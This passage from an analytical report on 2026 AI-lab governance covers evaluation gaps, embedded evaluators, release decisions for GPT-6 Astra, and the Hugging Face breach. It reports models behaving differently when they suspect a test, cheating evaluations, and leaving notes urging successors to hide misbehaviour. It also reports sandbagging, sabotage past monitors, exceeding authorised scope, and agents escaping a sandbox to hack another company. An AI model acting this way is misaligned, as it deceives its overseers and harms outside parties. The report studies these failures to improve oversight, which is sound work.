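However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the training made them do this more explicitly. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this suspicion from the reasoning and decreased when they added it, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected a test. It is unclear how much of it would remain in ordinary use, where the models would have less reason to suspect one.

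Running more tests doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, but a model that recognises every test could pass 3,000 of them and behave differently with the first customer. Testers can make the tests more realistic, or watch what the model does in real internal work, where the developer can still intervene.

The models wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested, so researchers could edit those suspicions. If later models reason less openly, as Pachocki fears, testers may not know when a model has recognised a test.

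### Tests that models have outgrown

Tests can stop being informative even when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, testers can't tell whether it is slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires.

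Scores are even harder to interpret when models cheat. METR measures models partly by how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks they can complete. When METR (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating.

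Many tests also use an outdated format. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how evaluators used to treat models like chatbots and ask them questions as a user would. A model that works for hours can go wrong in ways that no single answer reveals. The long-running internal model that OpenAI paused access to in 2026 had passed the tests for deployment, and OpenAI warned that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of real use.

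On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published a paper on gaps in safety evaluations. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the paper objects especially to tests that send a model one prompt and count how often it refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on such a test, even though it fails the people who most need a kind answer. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help.

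Testing with single prompts also misses harm that develops over a conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, then slowly turns the conversation into a plan for a romance scam, though each question might look innocent. To test for this, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

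Requiring a model to behave well throughout a conversation is a much stricter standard than testing it on single prompts. A model that gives a bad reply 2 per cent of the time would pass 98 per cent of single-prompt tests. If each reply were independent of the others, it would have a 33 per cent chance of failing at least once in a conversation of 20 replies. Real replies aren't independent, since a manipulative user builds on earlier answers, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

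Long conversations produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other AI models to grade it. Anthropic warns that these judges can miss harmful information and favour long answers and models from their own company. A judge might mark a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic therefore recommends involving specialists, such as biologists or psychologists, in defining what counts as harm and what a good answer would be. It also wants new test data, because a model may recognise questions that were in its training data.

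### What outside assessors see

Outside assessors can catch mistakes that a company's own testers all make, but their conclusions depend on what the company shows them. With ordinary access, they send prompts and read answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that such tests give a useful first look, but argues that assessors need deeper access to find deception and other behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. For example, training records could show whether a model resists shutdown less often because it became safer or because its developer trained it on something very similar to the test.

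METR has worked under several sets of terms in 2026. It tested GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning from a document alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more internal evidence, including interviews with staff. A separate METR team now works inside Anthropic.

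| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a "railfree" version, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, for 10 business days | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
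| AI research speed, November | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Require redactions in narrow categories, with no veto |

Deeper access gave METR more to report, but it also meant Anthropic had more to redact. In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers learned that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though they couldn't check much of the reasoning.

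Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a plausible reason to hide a training method, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its progress. It therefore helps that METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

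METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Other developers differ widely in how much testing they let outsiders do. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, Meta rose to fourth place, and xAI got a failing grade.

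### OpenAI's pledge and its agreements

After Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, Altman pledged on September 12, 2026, that OpenAI would do the same. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
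| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a further assessment is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

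Apollo's assessors get much more access than ordinary testers. They can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of a model, and look for signs that training rewarded subversion. One reason to look for these signs is that GPT‑5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

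But the assessors see less than an employee can. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains that the company may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes for its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one it got.

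Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could alert an assessor to a problem that nobody had thought to include in the agreement. If engineers turned off a monitor for a weekend because it kept crashing, someone would probably mention it to a colleague, but the official records of the training run might show only that there were no alerts.

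OpenAI had recently fired Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which AI companies promised independent assessments.

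The agreements may well satisfy the accord, and they are a reasonable pilot, especially because METR is free to decide what to look for in the training run. They don't yet satisfy Altman's pledge. OpenAI could get closer by letting assessors approach any employee in confidence, and it could still protect its trade secrets by keeping its control over confidential details in the published report.

### What Anthropic has done

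Anthropic took its first step on September 18 by announcing a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture has plenty of staff and knows how businesses use AI. But it also earns money by helping them deploy it, so it may be reluctant to report bad news.

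Anthropic took a stronger step on October 15, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

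METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission, and can object publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far. These terms are considerably better than OpenAI's and close to what Amodei promised, but they apply only to METR. SecureBio has narrower access, and Anthropic describes its other partnerships as early. Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

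Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside large banks because outsiders can't see the risks soon enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for a government, so banks can't choose or replace them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

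METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. METR is now working with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers will be able to compare its reports and see which company made it leave out more.

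## Reviewing the evidence and deciding on release

Outside assessors can publish their findings, but they can't stop a release. People inside the company decide whether to go ahead, usually with conflicting test results and a launch date already planned.

### From a test report to a decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff report automated test results in a Capabilities Report. The head of preparedness leads this work. According to SiliconANGLE's (2025) account of a job listing for the post, that person develops threat models, runs evaluations, sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release. One manager therefore has a large say in both where the thresholds lie and the evidence on whether a model has crossed them.

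The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion on this evidence. It then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes others. OpenAI wants SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes the group slightly more likely to let launches go ahead.

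The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without SAG, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Management appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. A member who kept opposing launches could lose the seat at the end of the year without being dismissed.

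The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above management. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees provide a smaller check. They may ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so management would have trouble hiding from them that it had overruled SAG.

OpenAI has added reviews at other points since then. In November 2026, it wrote that decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next "may be reviewed" with SAG, under the SSC's oversight, which leaves management free to choose which decisions SAG sees. OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) described as an advisory group.

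### Who decides elsewhere

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together on release, based on capability and safeguards reports much like OpenAI's. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy and tells the board about any breach that creates a material risk. This gives the officer more power than SAG has, at least on paper. But Jared Kaplan, who took over the post in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic, so his interests are much the same as the chief executive's. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two.

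Before a release, the two must share their decision and the reports behind it with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are outsiders who own no shares in the company. The Trust cannot veto a release, but Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of the directors over time, so it could eventually replace a board that ignored serious risks. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

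Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now also publishes risk reports, which assess its models together at a particular date. It tried out the format in October 2025 with a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, and judged that risk to be very low but above zero. One of its own teams and METR reviewed the argument. The August 2026 report, which METR partly disputed, is broader.

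A risk report can identify dangers that a launch review might miss, such as those from a model used daily but only by staff. It also puts disagreements on record. But it often comes too late to serve as a check on a particular release. METR's disagreement concerned models that existed on July 15, and anyone assessing a model finished in August would have to rely on its system card until the next report.

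Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by senior managers, and an AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. People outside a model's development team run some of the tests and report to the Responsibility and Safety Council. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, staff draw up a response plan, which a governance body has to approve. Google's framework of February 2025 listed the two councils and a Google-wide compliance council, joined by "and/or", as examples of such bodies. This goes further than OpenAI's arrangement, since a council that has to approve a plan can refuse it. But outsiders can't tell which council dealt with a given model, or whether Google's top management could overrule that council.

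In Microsoft's 2025 framework, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after receiving a recommendation, which has to argue that a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risks. Meta's framework of the same year describes a review by experts and company leaders from several disciplines. It defines these reviewers less clearly than the rules they must follow. Meta will not release a model whose risk remains "high" after safeguards, and will stop developing one whose risk remains "critical".

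| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its SSC can halt a release |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff, through two reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Trust only by choosing directors |
| Google DeepMind | Staff and the AGI Safety Council | One or more councils approve the response plan | Not published |
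| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the case for release | Executive officers or their delegates | Not published |
| Meta | Experts from several disciplines | Company leaders | Not published |

In every row, the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model.

### The choices they have

Reviewers rarely have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and abandoning it.

- *Release.* In April 2025, SAG determined that o3 and o4‑mini were below the High level in all of OpenAI's tracked categories, so the framework required no special safeguards.
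- *Release with limits.* The public gets the model, but it refuses some kinds of work, or the company watches how people use it and interrupts suspicious tasks.
- *Release to vetted users.* The company checks who the customers are and lets them use abilities that it withholds from everyone else.
- *Delay.* Staff fix a fault or build a safeguard first, and the model goes back to the reviewers.
- *Stop.* The company halts development too, as OpenAI's framework can require at the Critical level.

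OpenAI used most of these within four months of 2026.

### The rating of GPT‑6 Astra

On August 6, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused work that fell short of its new security rules, monitored all use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would also slow development until it had the right safeguards.

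OpenAI let work that met the new rules continue rather than impose the full halt that a Critical rating requires. As Help Net Security noted, Astra did not yet have that rating, so OpenAI could say that the duty to halt had not begun. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating in biology because of the same kind of uncertainty. Precaution was more burdensome this time, and OpenAI applied it less fully.

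The evidence for the rating came from several kinds of test. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built another version with 20 flaws that had only recently become public. In that test, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about.

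OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, but no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into the core of a well-protected operating system in under 12 hours.

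The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. This counts in the company's favour, because it could have cited Irregular and argued that one browser and one operating system are not the "many" hardened systems in its definition of Critical. However, the rating may have hurt OpenAI less than a Critical rating in biology would have, because it is partly an advertisement to buyers of defensive cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue.

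In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Sol. An attacker with 20 such tricks could still expect one or two to get past the model itself (20 × 0.085 = 1.7). OpenAI relies on separate classifiers, account checks and monitoring to catch those.

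The reviewers also had to consider Astra's own behaviour. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. GPT‑5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. But Astra had become harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could perform badly on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past them.

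These findings are hard to weigh together, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model could have hidden bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) replies that most of the evasion happened when testers had asked for it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The Institute ran out of time to test how well people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent, where monitoring matters most.

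OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after declining to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced cyber work, including writing a demonstration attack for a known flaw, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains. A small group of testers got the fuller abilities first. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Reviewers needed that caution before the release, and the public would also have benefited from it then.

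OpenAI published far more evidence for this decision than companies usually do. However, neither "Path to Astra" nor the safety overview mentions SAG or names anyone who made the decision. Readers can follow the argument for releasing the model, but they can't learn from those two documents whether any reviewers disagreed.

### A model for vetted customers and a model held back

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it had also rated Critical. According to CNA, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised security testing, could use the model.

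Refusals can't provide much of the protection in a model made for this work. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that it had trained an earlier model in the series to refuse less often. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Beyond that, the main protection is OpenAI's choice of customers, which the Preparedness Framework calls trust-based access. This approach makes sense for defenders, who need to see an attack work before they can be sure of a fix.

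But the protection weakens as the list of customers grows, and OpenAI planned to include every approved Daybreak Red customer within weeks. If each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent with 10 customers and about 39 per cent with 500. The reviewers' decision in November therefore depended on the number of customers, which could change after they had decided.

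Between these two releases, OpenAI held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

This is the best recent evidence that a safety finding can stop a planned launch at OpenAI. It also shows how quickly a good result can go out of date, since OpenAI had advertised staying within scope as one of Astra's strengths only a few weeks before. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers small updates mainly when they bring an unexpected jump in capability. An update that is no more capable but behaves much worse could fall outside the framework. OpenAI tested GPT‑6.1 Astra's behaviour anyway, but the framework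 should probably require this for updates of any size.

### Two earlier failures of review

Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT‑4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo described this to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT‑4, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

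OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT‑4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

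The test was small and seems to have done no great harm. It matters because the review body had the power to say no, but the people running the test went ahead without giving it the chance, so they never had to argue with the reviewers or overrule them.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had full legal authority to do this. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him, including Toner, left the board.

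The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because directors who can't trust what they are told about safety reviews have a reason to act even if they have no concerns about a product.

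The crisis showed that a legal right is of little use when the staff and the main investor refuse to accept its use. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could delay a single model. Nobody loses their job in a delay and the chief executive stays in place, so employees would have much less reason to revolt.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business with capped profits. On October 28, 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. It still appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

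The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation. It had been able to delay releases since September 2024, but the board had granted that power and could have withdrawn it. In 2025, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to be satisfied before the restructuring could proceed. Under those commitments, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

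The committee's formal power over a launch is therefore probably stronger than before and harder to remove quietly, but its independence is less certain. At the time of the restructuring, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, was also a director of the company. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards would still have to switch between considering the mission alone and considering a business with investors, sometimes at the same meeting.

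### Can an advisory group stop a launch?

If SAG recommends on a Monday that OpenAI delay a model, and the chief executive still wants to release it on Thursday, SAG can't prevent the release. For the SSC to stop it, someone has to tell the committee, which then has to read the evidence, meet and order a halt, all within three days. The framework gives the committee "visibility", but it does not require management to report a rejected recommendation before the launch or to wait for an answer. The committee could therefore learn of the disagreement too late to act, despite its authority, just as directors with ample authority missed the test in India.

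SAG can still influence decisions without a veto. An executive who ignores its written warning leaves a record that employees, directors and perhaps a court can read later, and most executives would rather avoid that. A team may also change a model before the review because it expects SAG to object. An outsider would struggle to tell this kind of influence from automatic approval. If SAG recommended release 20 times in a row and management agreed each time, the managers might respect SAG's judgement, or SAG might have learned what they want to hear. Only cases where they disagreed would show which is true, and OpenAI has not published any.

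There is still a reasonable case for leaving the decision with executives. Someone has to weigh the harm that a cyber model could do against the attacks it could help prevent, and a safety group that answers only for the harm will tend to oppose release. Executives can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it announced restrictions on Astra the day after its finding. They are also easier to hold responsible if a release goes wrong, because members of a committee can blame each other. Advisers may speak more freely when their doubts don't automatically block a launch. If SAG had a veto, managers would have a stronger reason to fill it with people who rarely used it.

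The argument depends on somebody holding the executives to account. If a release helps criminals break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm, while the company has already earned the revenue. The public also can't blame an executive for rejecting good advice if it never finds out what the advice was.

OpenAI could make SAG much harder to ignore while keeping the chief executive's right to decide. Before a release, management would have to send the SSC any recommendation it rejected, with its reasons for rejecting it, and wait a few days for a response. Urgent security fixes could be exempt. If SAG and management nearly always agree, the rule would rarely delay a release.

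## Governing training and internal use, and responding to incidents

A review before launch can keep a dangerous model away from customers, but by then the model may have spent months running inside the company with access to real computers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so it wasn't due for a launch review. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but they weren't running in the evaluation. OpenAI was therefore monitoring its own use of the model less closely than it monitored customers' use of a weaker one.

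The company's written rules had a similar gap. The Preparedness Framework of 2025 required OpenAI to have safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and no model had that rating in July. In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI wrote that risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's lifecycle, which leaves the timing to the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the breach either.

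A company that decides not to launch a model still has the model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi), quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that GPT‑6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. OpenAI still hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, and a launch review does not cover that training.

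### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could turn software flaws into working attacks. It used the internal research model and GPT‑5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox without internet access. They began communicating with one another, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

- **Late May.** OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation run, Constantin reports.
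- **Early July.** Agents compromised a shared internal service, which caused an outage.
- **July 11–13.** Agents attacked Hugging Face. For several days OpenAI's employees did not know, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face announced the breach. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but did not yet know whose, as Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* explains.
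- **July 20.** OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents and moved to contain them.
- **July 21.** OpenAI disclosed this in a blog post, which ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* covered.
- **August 26.** OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published an investigation of their own.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The incident also exposed credentials for four accounts on four services, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

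OpenAI and METR give somewhat different accounts of what the agents were after. In July, OpenAI wrote that the model had looked for secret information "that it could use to cheat the evaluation". METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The remedy depends on the motive. A company can store an answer key more securely, but agents that break into computers to learn how they are graded could do so on almost any task with a grader, including most reinforcement learning.

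Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow News that calling a model rogue lets the company avoid saying that it messed up its own experiment. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment. The escapes in May make it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. A better sandbox would have contained the agents, but OpenAI would still have had models that tried to get out.

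### How well OpenAI handled it

An incident procedure has roughly five steps. Staff detect the problem, judge how serious it is (triage), contain it, find the cause, and report it to the people affected and to the public. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a similar framework from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It starts with preparation, in which a company decides which events count as triggers and who does what when one occurs. The researchers designed the framework for models already on the market, but it works just as well for a training run.

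OpenAI detected the July attack far too late. It has since replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new attack, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what had happened. Even so, an alert that early would have given the security team plenty of time to stop the agents.

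Triage was probably the worse failure. In late May, OpenAI knew that models were escaping and didn't treat this as a reason to stop. The agents reached Hugging Face through a different flaw that OpenAI didn't know about, so fixing whatever had gone wrong in May might not have been enough. The May escapes were important because of what they showed about the agents' behaviour. If OpenAI had already required evaluations to end after any escape, nobody would have needed to guess how serious the first one was.

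Containment began a week after the attack ended. The search for the cause went better, since OpenAI gave outside investigators access and published its own report within about five weeks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, contains almost no direct quotes from the models' reasoning. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked for complete records of what the agents did, but by late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them.

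OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack just one day after working out that its agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had investigated the attack without knowing where it came from. Commercial AI tools would not process the attack code, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 actions.

Australia's government also received late notice, in its case about the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came out after the attack on Hugging Face. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what the intruder saw or warn anyone. A developer can notify a possible victim before it understands the cause, so the notification deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion.

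OpenAI reacted much faster on September 20, when a network misconfiguration gave a research model in training limited internet access and the model queried a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, but this time staff could investigate during the run.

OpenAI also changed how it reports misbehaviour that causes no public emergency. On September 16, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

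Two months later, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the state may be counting events that OpenAI considers trivial. Outsiders can't compare the six reports with the 80 alleged incidents unless they know what each side counts. OpenAI could help by publishing the total number of incidents at each level of severity, including those it doesn't describe.

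### The pauses

"Pausing training" can mean anything from holding back one run to stopping nearly all work on the best models. OpenAI stopped different things in August and September, and Anthropic announced a delay in November.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Research environments had to meet stricter security requirements |
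| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | The run itself | Until August 28 | Smaller runs had to provide more evidence of alignment and test the safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI had to be confident in its additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | None; Anthropic called it a precaution | The start of the next model's training | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress on safety and security |

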